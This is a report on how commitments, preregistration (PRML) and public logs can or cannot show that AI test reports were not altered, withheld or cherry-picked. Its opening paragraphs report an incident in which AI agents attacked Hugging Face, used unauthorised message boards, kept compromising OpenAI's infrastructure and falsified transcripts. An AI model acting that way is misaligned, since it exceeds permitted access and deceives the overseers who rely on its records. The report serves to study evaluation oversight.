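Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR reported that the agents made errors its staff did not notice for some time, and probably made others that remain undiscovered. Readers of the published findings therefore rely on OpenAI for the data, on an OpenAI model for much of the analysis, and on METR and Redwood for spot checks of both.

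The largest omissions came from the agreed scope. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators were not to examine the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to fix the problem. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as the investigators' report. The investigators had not seen it beforehand and had not checked its claims.

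Readers know about these limits because METR listed them. A commitment to the evidence would not have revealed them, since it covers only what someone chose to collect, but it could help with a smaller restriction. OpenAI let the investigators quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. Their private report had more than a hundred, so they paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. If OpenAI had committed to the transcripts, a court or regulator could later obtain the originals, confirm that they were unchanged and compare them with the paraphrases, though ordinary readers could not.

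On 28 July, the day before it agreed the scope of this investigation with OpenAI, METR set out what a fuller one would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the list includes running all the models involved to see whether they behave the same way in similar situations. This would make an incident investigation more like a repeatable test and show how the models tend to behave, but the transcripts would still be the only evidence of what they did in July.

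It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack to California. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that it arguably did not, partly because nothing then public showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The falsified transcripts strengthen the case for deception. The requirement of a materially increased catastrophic risk is still hard to meet, because the attack injured nobody and caused limited financial harm. If OpenAI did file a report, the public has no right to see it.

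### Two aviation records at NASA

Since 1976, American aviation has had a neutral third party of the kind Brundage and colleagues proposed for AI. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report safety problems in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can punish them, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. NASA removes the names and returns the identifying part of the form to the reporter, with a stamp to prove the date.

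A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, prohibits the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone, except when they concern accidents or crimes. Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, a pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty. This gives pilots a strong reason to report, and NASA has received well over a million reports.

NASA publishes anonymised reports in a searchable database, but only a portion of those it receives. It could easily add a commitment by printing each report's hash on the slip it returns and publishing a list of all the hashes. Any pilot could then check that their report was on the list, but the list would not show how many pilots had not reported. Because some incidents go unreported, NASA warns that the number of reports about a problem does not show how often the problem occurs.

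NASA tried to fill this gap with a survey, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service. From 2001 to 2004, interviewers telephoned about 24,000 pilots and asked how often they had experienced events such as near collisions and bird strikes. Because NASA chose whom to ask, it could estimate rates, which it could not do from voluntary reports.

The Associated Press requested the results under the Freedom of Information Act, and in 2007 NASA refused. A senior official wrote that releasing them could damage the airlines' commercial welfare and public confidence in the airlines. NASA had also told the contractor that ran the survey to delete its copies of the data. After the refusal became news, the House science committee held a hearing on 31 October. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, disowned the commercial argument there and promised to release data. He also said NASA had not validated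 the survey's findings. NASA published a redacted version on 31 December.

NASA was legitimately concerned about privacy because it had promised the pilots confidentiality, and a detailed account of a rare event could identify one of them. Griffin's doubts about the method may also have been reasonable. But NASA could have published the results and explained those doubts, and it had originally said it was withholding the results to protect the airlines.

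This refusal was already public, so no commitment was needed to expose it. If the interviewers had committed to each answer separately as they collected it, readers could have checked whether the answers NASA released in December matched what the pilots had said, and counted the answers it left out. The data survived because people objected in time. If the contractor had deleted its copies and NASA had then lost its own, the commitments would have been useless.

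### Medical device reports that the public could not see

American makers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions linked to their products. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE, which doctors and researchers use to look for dangerous devices. But from the late 1990s, the FDA allowed some manufacturers to send periodic "alternative summary reports" of problems it considered well understood, and these did not appear in MAUDE.

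In March 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that medical device manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents to non-public FDA files since 2016. For surgical staplers, the FDA's public database, MAUDE, contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the non-public files contained nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. The FDA ended the non-public reporting programme and in June 2019 made the files public. They held about 5.7 million reports going back to 1999.

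The programme reduced paperwork on familiar problems so that FDA staff could concentrate on new ones, and the agency had the information all along. But a surgeon who searched MAUDE for staplers in 2016 would have found 84 genuine reports and no indication that thousands more existed.

Whether commitments would have warned the surgeon depends on what the FDA committed to. Several incidents could share one summary file, so a single hash for each file would have concealed how many incidents there were. A separate public hash for every incident, labelled with the type of device, would have shown that thousands of stapler reports existed beyond the 84 that were public. The FDA could have achieved much the same without cryptography by publishing the total, but the surgeon would have had to trust its count.

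## How can a custodian mislead readers about committed records?

A custodian can mislead readers without altering any committed record, because it can choose which records to open, when to open them and how to describe them. Whether it can also alter a record unnoticed depends mostly on who computed and published the commitment.

### Who makes the commitment

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with the simplest kind of custodian, a "digital safety-deposit box". A client sends a document to a service, which records the date and keeps a copy. Anyone who later doubts the client's version can compare it with that copy. But the service can read the document while it holds it, damage or lose its copy, or agree with the client to record a false date. To keep the document private, Haber and Stornetta had the client compute a hash and send only that. A custodian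 of AI test reports usually has to hold the reports themselves, but it still matters who computes the hash.

Suppose the evaluator computes and publishes commitments to all eight reports before handing any over. Any reader who checks the evaluator's list will notice if the custodian changes 61.4 to 96.4, but won't know whom to blame. The custodian can reply that the evaluator committed to one report and delivered another, and an evaluator who regretted a harsh report could have done that. The evaluator can open the commitment to show that it committed to 61.4, but this doesn't prove what it sent the custodian.

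Readers have much less protection if the custodian makes the commitments after it receives the reports. It can change report 6 before hashing it, and readers will still see all eight reports match their commitments. The evaluator may notice, because it has its own copy, but readers then have to decide which organisation to believe. A confidentiality agreement may also stop the evaluator from speaking. The commitments still let readers detect any changes the custodian makes after publishing them. If the custodian has to publish them on the day it receives the reports, it has only hours to decide whether to cheat, whereas waiting until the end of the year lets it first see which results cause trouble.

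A receipt signed by both sides settles most of these disputes. It works as follows.

1. The evaluator sends the custodian the eight reports, their nonces and their commitments.
2. The custodian hashes each report with its nonce and checks the result against the commitment.
3. The custodian signs a dated statement that lists the eight commitments and confirms that it holds a matching report for each.
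4. The evaluator checks the list and the date and adds its own signature. Both keep a copy.

The custodian's check is essential because, without it, the custodian could later claim that it signed for a list of hashes and never received a report matching the sixth hash.

Suppose the custodian publishes a score of 96.4 and the evaluator objects that it wrote 61.4. Each gives the reader a report and a nonce. If only the evaluator's version matches the receipt, the change happened on the custodian's side, because the custodian signed that it once held the matching report. If only the custodian's version matches, the evaluator changed the report. The two versions can't both match, because the commitment is binding. The custodian also can't deny receiving report 6.

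A receipt doesn't protect readers if its two signatories collude, because they can write a new report 6 and sign a new receipt with the old date. To rule this out, someone else must hold a copy of the original receipt, or an independent service must timestamp it.

### Missing and unopened reports

If an evaluator under pressure, or a custodian that makes the commitments itself, never commits to report 6, readers will see nothing wrong with the other seven. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes audits for AI agents that do research, in which an independent authority registers records before a run begins so that a run without a result leaves a visible gap.

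A complete public list shows that one report is still closed, but readers can't tell from an unopened commitment whether the report contains an embarrassing score or instructions for making a weapon. The custodian could also leave two of the good reports closed so that report 6 doesn't stand out. A reader who gets each report with its own commitment, and never sees the list, can't tell that any are missing.

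### Ten runs and one opening

Repeating a test gives a custodian more results to choose from. Suppose an unsafe model passes a noisy test 20% of the time, because its answers vary and the evaluator draws different requests for each run. The evaluator runs the test ten times and commits to each report separately. If the runs are independent, the probability that the model passes at least once is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

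A custodian who holds both passing and failing reports can mislead readers by disclosing only a pass. The disclosed report is genuine and matches its commitment, which the evaluator made before anyone chose which report to show.

A custodian can mislead readers by opening a passing result without disclosing how many times the test was run. Suppose a safe model passes 95% of the time, an unsafe model passes 20% of the time, and a reader initially considers the two equally likely. If the evaluator ran the test once and the model passed, the probability that it is safe rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%. If the custodian picked a pass from ten runs, the probability is only about 53%, because safe and unsafe models would both usually pass at least once. The opened report could be identical in both cases. A stricter test helps, but not enough, because an unsafe model that passes only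 5% of the time still has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten runs.

A custodian could have ten hashes timestamped, show readers one properly timestamped commitment, and never mention the other nine, because a timestamping service can sign hashes without publishing them. A public list of all ten commitments would let readers ask about the rest.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

AI developers have chosen among repeated results in a similar way on Chatbot Arena, although its ranking doesn't use commitments. Users there give a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model then turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents.

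Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled these contests from January to March 2025 and counted the models that companies were testing privately. They found 27 variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. A separate ranking for models that process images had another 16 from Meta. Companies could test several variants and publish only the score of the one they preferred.

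The study is less clear about how much a company gains from this. It reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Its experiment on the real ranking is easier to interpret. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the ranking, and they disclosed that some of them had submitted models to it.

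Arena, which runs the ranking, disputed much of this. It said it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. It objected that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation in their simulation arbitrarily. By its own analysis, private testing added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the gain shrank towards zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was within ordinary statistical noise.

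Arena is right about the identical copies, but a company can benefit from noise if it sees several scores before choosing one. The margins of error in that experiment were about 20 points either way, wide enough that the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes narrow the margins, which helps explain why Arena's estimate is lower.

Arena's point about new votes is stronger. People continue to vote on a model after its release, and their votes gradually correct a lucky score. Any real advantage of the chosen variant remains, and Arena thinks it is good that developers can find their best model this way. If a company had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena also said it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

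A lucky pass in a committed test report goes uncorrected until someone repeats the test, and other organisations rarely do. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. With both rules, readers would know how many attempts a company made to get its score, which they can't learn from a commitment to the winning score.

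### Letting chance decide what to open

Readers can also stop the holder from choosing which items to open. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) proposes a protocol for this called NoCherry. The holder commits to every item in a collection, registers the commitment with several independent servers, and then has to open whichever items a public random number selects. A network of computers publishes a new number every three seconds, and the protocol uses one generated after the holder commits.

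This works well for a large collection with many bad items, such as a set of test questions. If the draw opens 10% of the items, it will include at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time. If only one item is bad, the draw will include it just 10% of the time. The method is a poor fit for the eight reports because a draw of two would miss report 6 three times out of four.

A holder could also register several commitments to the same items, each in a different order, and show readers only the one whose random sample missed the bad items. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that with ten bad items among 1,000 and a 10% sample, the chance of getting a sample with no bad items rises from 35% with one attempt to 88% with five. To prevent this, the holder and the reader agree on a name for the audit beforehand, and each server accepts only one commitment under that name.

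The holder learns the result of the draw as soon as the random number appears, so it could still abandon an unlucky draw, blame a server for not responding, and start again under a new name. NoCherry therefore has readers ask the servers directly which commitment they registered. If the holder can't produce a complete set of openings for that commitment, the audit fails, even if the server really was at fault. This procedure covers only the items the holder committed to, so someone else has to check that the collection was complete.

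### Refusing, delaying and summarising

If the custodian refuses to open report 6, or claims to have lost it, readers see a commitment but no report. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) considers the simpler case in which the person who made a commitment fails to open it. Observers can then show that the person misbehaved, but can't tell whether the person destroyed the document, is hiding it, or committed to nonsense.

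When a custodian can't open a commitment, readers may not know who is responsible. The custodian could have lost the report, or the evaluator could have supplied the wrong nonce. A signed receipt narrows this down by showing that the custodian once held both the report and a working nonce, but it doesn't show whether the custodian later lost them by accident.

Readers could assume the worst and count an unopened report as a failed test. Kroll and colleagues compare this approach to a rule in American federal courts, which may presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to a party that failed to take reasonable steps to keep it and meant to deprive the other side of it. Assuming the worst would be harsh on a custodian whose disk had failed, but a dishonest custodian would gain nothing by losing a bad report. It would be fairer if the evaluator had committed to the score and the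 dangerous requests separately, because the custodian would then have no safety reason to withhold the score.

Delay is harder to object to, because a commitment has no deadline for opening. Suppose the custodian opens seven reports in March, when the developer releases the model, and report 6 in September, when a newer model has replaced it. In March, readers see that report 6 is still closed, but the custodian might open it the next day. In September, the timestamp shows them that the report is at least six months old, but by then they have relied on the other seven. If the evaluator had published an opening date with each commitment, readers would have known in March that report 6 was late, though they still couldn't have opened it.

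A custodian can also open every commitment and still mislead people who read only its summary. If the model scored 97 on each of the other seven tests, its average over all eight is about 92.6. If the tests were of equal size, the custodian could truthfully say that "the model refused more than 92% of dangerous requests on average", but this would hide the weakness in one language. Readers can find the 61.4 if they read the reports, but not if the custodian publishes only the average. The commitments don't cover the wording of its announcement.

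A custodian can mislead readers in a similar way when parts of a report are committed separately. It could open the page showing that the evaluator tested the model in a less common language, but leave the score unopened. Readers would probably find this reassuring.

A custodian can also apply good results to the wrong model in a summary. Luck and colleagues describe a company that passes an audit and then switches to a model nobody has checked. Their remedy includes a commitment to the model itself, which customers can use to check that the company still runs the one that passed. Readers could open all eight commitments to reports and still not know whether the model they use today is the one the evaluator tested.

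### Different readers, leaks and collusion

A custodian could give a regulator a list of eight commitments and customers a renumbered list of seven. Every report that either group opened would match its commitment. Neither group would notice the discrepancy unless they compared lists or witnesses had signed one public version. The custodian couldn't easily do this if the evaluator had already published all eight commitments somewhere everyone looks.

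Readers also can't tell from the commitments whether the custodian has leaked a test. If an employee of the custodian gives the developer the requests from test 6, the developer can train its next model to refuse those particular requests. The evaluator might then record a much better score and commit to it in good faith. Readers would see a real improvement on the test but no sign that the model still fails on similar requests.

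A commitment can also make a leak more convincing, because anyone who obtains report 6 and its nonce can prove that the copy is genuine. If the evaluator kept the nonces and gave the custodian only the reports, the custodian could more plausibly dismiss a leaked copy as a fake. But the custodian couldn't check the reports against the commitments before signing a receipt, or open a commitment if the evaluator went out of business.

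The developer may ask the custodian to do any of these things. Readers can often still rely on the evaluator, which has its own copies and a reason to object. If the evaluator joins in, the three can write eight favourable reports, make new commitments to them and claim the commitments are a year old. Readers would see a complete and consistent set.

Only evidence from outside the group can expose the false date, and a single outside server may not be enough. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest server can backdate a commitment and that readers can't detect this from its receipt. In their scheme, readers therefore choose several servers in advance and require a receipt from each, so backdating a commitment would require all of them to lie.

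Haber and Stornetta proposed two other defences against a dishonest timestamping service. In one, each certificate includes information from the certificate before it. To insert a backdated document, the service would have to produce a false chain of later certificates long enough to satisfy the most suspicious checker. In the other, the document's hash determines which clients of the service must sign it. If one client in ten is dishonest and the rules require twenty signatures, a cheat would have to try about 10^20 versions of the document to get twenty dishonest signers. Both methods protect only the date, so the group could still open seven correctly dated reports and withhold the eighth.

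The table below covers a bare commitment, without a receipt, an independent timestamp or a public log.

| Way of misleading readers | What a bare commitment does about it |
|---|---|
| Making an altered report match the original commitment | Prevents it |
| Publishing an altered report after the evaluator has published the commitment | Detects it, if readers check the evaluator's list |
| Altering a report before making the commitment | Leaves it untouched |
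| Never committing to a report | Leaves it untouched |
| Opening only the favourable reports | Detects that some are unopened, if readers have the full list |
| Repeating a test and showing only the best result | Leaves it untouched, if the other commitments stay private |
| Refusing to open a report, or claiming to have lost it | Detects the failure to open, but not the reason |
| Delaying an opening | Leaves it untouched |
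| Publishing a misleading summary | Leaves it untouched |
| Showing different collections to different readers | Leaves it untouched |
| Leaking a report | Leaves it untouched |
| Colluding to write and backdate a new set of reports | Leaves it untouched |

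## What does a commitment made before a test prove about its result?

A commitment made before a test can show that the evaluator did not change its criteria after committing to them. It can't show that the score is right, that the evaluator had not already tried the test, or that the evaluator ran the test only once.

It matters whether the evaluator sets the pass mark before or after seeing the score, because any score passes if the mark is low enough. The model in the running example scored 61.4 on test 6, so an evaluator who had seen that score could pass the model by setting the mark at 60. An evaluator who always set the mark just below the score would pass every model, safe or unsafe, and readers would learn nothing from a pass.

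The figure of 61.4 would still be informative, but it also depends on choices the evaluator can make after the test. Suppose that in 12% of its answers the model warned the user and then helped anyway. If the evaluator counted these answers as refusals, the figure would rise to 73.4.

Researchers in other fields guard against this with *preregistration*. They record their question and method before they collect data, as drug companies do in clinical-trial registries.

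### Fixing a pass mark with PRML

In 2026, C. Öztürk published PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest), a file format for preregistering a single AI test. Öztürk also runs a public registry and maintains falsify, the software that creates and checks the files. For test 6, the procedure would run as follows.

1. The evaluator fills in nine fields in a short text file, the manifest.
2. The software puts the manifest into a standard form and computes its SHA-256 hash.
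3. An independent service timestamps the hash. The evaluator can also have it entered in Rekor, a public transparency log.
4. The evaluator runs the test.
5. Anyone with the manifest, the recorded hash and the reported score can run the checker, which returns PASS, FAIL or TAMPERED.

| Field | Possible entry for test 6 |
|---|---|
| Version | The version of PRML |
| Claim ID | A unique identifier |
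| Creation time | Date and time |
| Metric | Share of dangerous requests refused |
| Comparator | At least |
| Threshold | 90 |
| Dataset | A name for the set of requests, and its hash |
| Seed | The number that determines the test's random choices |
| Producer | The evaluator |

In the software's example, the pass mark is 0.85 and the score is 0.934, so the checker returns PASS. If someone then lowers the mark to 0.80, the checker returns TAMPERED, even though the score is above both marks.

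The standard form was harder to define than Öztürk expected. According to *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML*, Python, Rust and JavaScript wrote the number 0.000001 in three different ways, so the same manifest had three different hashes. An honest evaluator could have appeared to cheat because of the programming language they used. The format now prescribes how to write such numbers.

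An evaluator who wants to keep the pass mark private can publish only the hash and its timestamps. None of the nine fields is a nonce, but the claim ID can serve as one because the software generates an ID that includes up to 74 random bits. That is far fewer than 256, but still too many for most attackers to search. An evaluator who numbered its claims 1, 2 and 3 would lose this protection.

The nine fields also don't identify the model or explain how to grade an answer, so the evaluator could still reclassify the half-hearted refusals without changing the hash. falsify-inspect's *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* connects the format to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. It says that changing the model version afterwards breaks the hash, but this can only be true if the evaluator wrote the version into the manifest.

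### Whether the run came after the commitment

In a funding request on Manifund, a site where donors support projects, Öztürk writes that PRML proves the bar was set before the test but does not prove that the result is correct.

Even the second sentence is slightly too strong. A timestamp shows that the manifest existed by a certain time, but not that the run came later, and falsify's own receipts include this warning. The evaluator could run test 6 on Monday, see the score of 61.4, lock a manifest with a pass mark of 60 on Tuesday, and report a run on Wednesday.

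Fixing the seed in advance stops the evaluator from trying several seeds after the lock and reporting the best result, but the evaluator can still rehearse the test with that seed before the lock. Readers would have better evidence that the lock came first if the test needed something that did not exist on Tuesday. For example, the evaluator could use a public random number generated on Wednesday to choose the requests. It would also help if the developer gave the evaluator access to the model only on Wednesday, unless the developer had already rehearsed the test and passed on the score.

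PRML also lacks a standard way to connect a manifest to evidence from the run. In August, Öztürk called this the main remaining technical gap and budgeted $13,000 of a $30,000 plan to close it. By November, falsify had commands for this purpose. But the checker's user types in the score, and the documentation still warned that the score is whatever the person who ran the test says it is.

An evaluator using PRML can also disclose results selectively. After a bad result, they could keep the manifest private, lock a new one with different settings, and publish only the new one. Öztürk acknowledges that the file format can't prevent this.

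An evaluator could effectively choose the pass mark after seeing the score, even with a single run. Suppose it locks ten sealed manifests for test 6, with pass marks from 50 to 95 in steps of 5. The model scores 61.4, and the evaluator opens only the manifest with the mark of 60. That manifest's timestamp is genuine and predates the run. The other nine appear in the registry only as hashes and dates, so a reader can't tell that they concern the same test.

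Öztürk proposes three remedies: publish the manifest before the run, have an outside registrar issue the claim IDs in sequence, or record the claim with an external preregistration service. Publishing the full manifest would prevent the trick with ten pass marks, because readers would see all ten. Sequential IDs would help with repeated runs, because if a registrar had issued numbers 41 to 50 to one evaluator and only 43 ever appeared, readers could ask about the other nine. An external record adds little if the evaluator can also create ten external records.

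The format has one substantial public example, Öztürk's test of how well SynthID-Text, a watermark for AI-written text, survives attempts to remove it. The project timestamped six pass marks on 11 October 2026, before the date it gives for the start of the main run. The watermark met 8 of 12 outcomes, and the four misses are modest evidence that nobody fitted the marks to the results. The project also published every output, which is more useful because readers can redo the scoring instead of trusting the reported result.

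### When a signed test plan is enough

An assurance firm told Öztürk that its managed assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing starts. Öztürk called this the best objection so far and accepted that the need for another layer of checking might be narrower than expected.

The objection is convincing when the firm and its client are the only readers. Both have a copy of the plan, so each would notice if the other changed the pass mark. It is weaker for outsiders, who never see the plan, especially if the firm and the client both want the model to pass, because they could agree on a new plan and backdate it. A hash would expose the change, but if they emailed the plan to a regulator before the test, the regulator's copy would expose it just as well.

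Öztürk set a public test of whether anyone needs PRML. The project will go into maintenance unless, by 1 February 2027, someone who relies on evaluations requires a PRML receipt before accepting an evaluation, a customer completes a paid engagement that uses the format, or an existing testing framework builds it in as an option.

The original deadline was 1 December 2026, and the original criterion was adoption by a framework. Öztürk changed both and published a correction on 29 August, stating that an internal record already contained the changes. People can still revise a preregistered plan, sometimes for good reasons, but preregistration lets readers see the revision and judge the reasons. In this case, readers can see the revision because Öztürk chose to announce it.

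At the end of August, no one had completed a paid pilot. In mid-November, falsify still had a single maintainer, and nobody outside the project had written another implementation.

### Committing to a score before learning the model's name

A commitment can also fix a score before the judge is given the name of the model it is scoring. Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers, and a judge may give higher scores to a famous model or to one from its own family. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) proposes a scheme to prevent this bias using a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain so that no single one can rewrite it.

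1. The judge receives an answer without the name of the model that wrote it.
2. The judge chooses a score and a nonce, hashes them together, and posts the hash on the blockchain.
3. Once the blockchain has confirmed the hash, the other model reveals its identity.
4. The judge submits the score and the nonce. A program on the blockchain recomputes the hash and records the score as verified if the two match.

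Pardasani and Singh ran a pilot to test whether naming the model that wrote an answer affects its score. The pilot used ordinary web sessions, not the blockchain. Three models answered 58 questions, half factual and half political or about preferences. Seven models, including those three, scored the answers with and without the author's name, but none scored its own. On political questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored GPT OSS 120B's answers 1.56 points higher when the name was shown. This result came from nine questions and had a p-value of 0.0033, so a difference at least that large would be very unlikely if the name had no effect.

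But the pilot included 36 main comparisons of this kind, one for each of 18 pairs of judge and author in each of two main categories of question. Three of the 36 had a p-value below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about two. A standard correction for this many comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.0014, and the lowest was 0.0042. One of the 36 rested on only six questions. Pardasani and Singh made further comparisons on smaller groups of questions, and the figure of 0.0033 comes from one of these.

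The paper also defines the effect inconsistently. Its formula subtracts the score with the name from the score without it, so a positive gap should mean that the name lowered the score, but the paper reports positive gaps as increases.

Names may well influence judges, and Pardasani and Singh cite earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. But this pilot is too small to establish that names have an effect, as they partly acknowledge by calling for larger samples. If they had preregistered the comparison between Llama and GPT OSS as their main one, 0.0033 would have been much stronger evidence.

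They also claim that the blockchain scheme reduces the need for outside researchers to check developers' results. If the blockchain is sound, nobody has to check whether the judge changed its score after learning the name, but several other questions remain.

- **Did the judge already know?** Pardasani and Singh admit that a judge might recognise a model by its style. The operator could also tell it, because the rule that hides the name is part of the judge's own program, which the operator controls.
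- **Is the score any good?** A careless score hashes as well as a careful one.
- **Did the judge open every score?** After learning the name, it could decline to submit a score it now regrets. The hash would stay on the blockchain without a score beside it.
- **Who runs the ledger?** The demonstration used Anvil, a program that simulates a blockchain on one computer, so whoever controlled that computer could have started again with a different history.

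The scheme also doesn't fit the case that Pardasani and Singh use to motivate it. They begin with the 79.8% score that DeepSeek reported in January 2025 for its R1 model on a mathematics contest. The contest problems have definite answers, so a biased judge was not the main worry. To check the score, someone outside DeepSeek had to give the model the problems and count the correct answers, with or without a blockchain.

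### Charging every audit to an error budget

Neither scheme limits the number of attempts, so an evaluator can still repeat a test until they get a pass by chance, as in the earlier example of ten runs and one opened report.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* deals with this in its Discovery Certification Protocol, which audits claims that an AI agent has discovered something through its own experiments. Before an audit starts, the protocol sets aside an *error budget*, the allowed probability of a wrong decision. Starting the audit uses up this budget, even if the audit fails or never finishes.

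Suppose an authority allows a developer five audits of one claim, with a total error budget of 0.05. If it allots 0.01 to each audit, the chance that any of the five wrongly passes the claim is at most 5%. The developer would gain nothing by abandoning an audit that was going badly, because that audit's 0.01 would still count against the budget.

The protocol also divides each audit's budget among its checks. In its main trials, four checks got 0.005 each and three got 0.01 each, for a total of 0.05. One of the 0.01 shares went to a test of whether the agent's experiments were necessary. Fresh agents received the same starting information as the original agent but none of its later measurements, and tried to match its result. In two trials on real data, none of the 96 fresh agents matched it.

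If a fresh agent succeeds with probability p, the chance that 96 independent agents all fail is (1 − p)^96. The budget for this check is 0.01, so the protocol finds the value of p at which that chance falls to 1%:

(1 − p)^96 = 0.01, which gives p ≈ 0.047

The protocol therefore gives 99% confidence that a fresh agent would match the result less than 4.7% of the time. To show that the match rate is below about 5%, an audit needs 59 failures if the check is allowed a 0.05 probability of error, but 90 if it is allowed only 0.01. A developer who uses up its error budget on weak claims will therefore need more runs to support a strong one.

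All of this depends on someone counting every audit the developer starts. If the developer secretly starts ten and reports one, only one counts against the budget. The expense won't prevent this, because one complete audit took 504 model sessions and cost only about $61.

Under the protocol, the independent authority mentioned earlier counts the runs by registering records before each one. It also holds the sealed test, so in principle nobody can start a real audit without asking it. Records from the company that supplies the model can also reveal runs missing from the list. For test 6, that company would be the developer. Its servers would record every run by the evaluator, unless it had given the evaluator a copy of the model, but it might prefer not to disclose runs with bad results.

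No such authority took part in the published trials. The researchers collected and checked the records themselves, and they marked every pass as a local decision without a formal certificate. Readers have to trust that they listed every start. The researchers disclosed at least one change of plan. They altered the rule for a session that ran out of time, and they reported the same verdict under both the old and the new rule.

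### How often testers publish their criteria

The available figures suggest that outsiders can rarely find out what an AI test was supposed to achieve, but they are weaker evidence of whether the testers had decided this beforehand.

Evaluation Cards, the survey of published results mentioned earlier, found its preregistration field filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks, according to Öztürk. Reuel and colleagues fill in their cards mostly by extracting information from existing documents, and they leave commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems. An empty field therefore means that the card contains no preregistration, but one may exist elsewhere. Most other fields are empty too, and the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation that the cards are meant to record.

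Öztürk also read the 29 case studies published through Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox in 2025 and 2026. The programme asks participants to publish the thresholds they used to interpret their results. By Öztürk's count, a reader can work out the rule that separated good results from bad in only 3 of the 29, and only one study gives an explicit number. Öztürk built a product to fill this gap and so has an interest in a low count, but published the classification of each study so that others can dispute it.

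This count measures only what the case studies disclose. A firm and its tester may have agreed on a threshold and left it out of the case study, as we would expect if the assurance firm's objection is right. Officials may not know the threshold either. The AI Verify Foundation, which helps firms in the programme find testers, says that neither it nor any regulator receives the test results unless the firm or the tester asks to share them and the recipient agrees.

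The only explicit number is 80%, which comes from an American benchmark for discrimination in hiring. Under that benchmark, each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. This kind of threshold needs no hash or timestamp, because it was public long before the test and the tester did not choose it. Few tests of dangerous requests have a threshold like this. If regulators or standards bodies published one, an evaluator would have much less room to adjust the pass mark, but could still adjust the grading.

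### Who can still mislead the reader

A reader who receives a preregistered report 6 relies on the timestamping service for the date. PRML offers two sources for it, the timestamp and the entry in Rekor, but both depend on Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. falsify checks the timestamp against a key from Sigstore, which also runs Rekor. Someone who gained control of Sigstore's keys might be able to fake both. The evaluator could reduce this risk by getting another timestamp from an unrelated service. Keys also expire or change, and Öztürk budgeted $3,000 to ensure that a receipt from 2026 can still be checked in 2036.

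The reader relies on whoever ran the test for the score. If that person publishes all the answers, as in the watermark test, others can regrade them, but they still have to trust that the answers came from the model named in the report and that nobody replaced the worst ones. Publishing all the answers is also a poor option for test 6, because some may be dangerous.

Finally, somebody has to count the attempts, including those that produced no report. PRML's registry can't currently do this because it accepts manifests without an account. An evaluator can submit ten manifests under ten different names, and nothing in the registry connects them.

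## Can a public log show that no record was left out?

A public log can show how many records its operator has entered and that none of them has since changed or disappeared, but not that every existing record was entered. Browsers have largely solved this problem for website certificates by rejecting any that lack a receipt from a log. An AI developer can run a test or publish a score without such a receipt.

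### One hash over eight reports

Suppose the custodian records C1 to C8, the evaluator's commitments to the eight reports, in a public log. Some logs have millions of entries and are harder to download in full than this list of eight, so their operators arrange the entries in a *Merkle tree*. The operator hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the *root*, is left.

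```
                   root
             /              \
        h1234                h5678
       /     \              /     \
     h12     h34          h56     h78
    /  \    /  \         /  \    /  \
   h1  h2  h3  h4       h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Here h6 is the hash of C6, h56 is the hash of h5 and h6 together, and so on up the tree. The operator signs the root along with the date and the number of entries.

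A reader who has C6 can check that it is in the log without seeing the other seven commitments. The operator supplies three hashes, h5, h78 and h1234, and the reader works up the tree.

1. Hash C6 to get h6.
2. Hash h5 and h6 together to get h56.
3. Hash h56 and h78 together to get h5678.
4. Hash h1234 and h5678 together, and compare the result with the signed root.

The three hashes are an *inclusion proof*. If C6 were not in the log, nobody could feasibly find hashes that lead from it to the signed root. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs about twenty hashes.

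Readers can use the signed number of entries to notice a withheld report without downloading the whole list. Checking only the inclusion proof for report 3 won't show them that another report was withheld.

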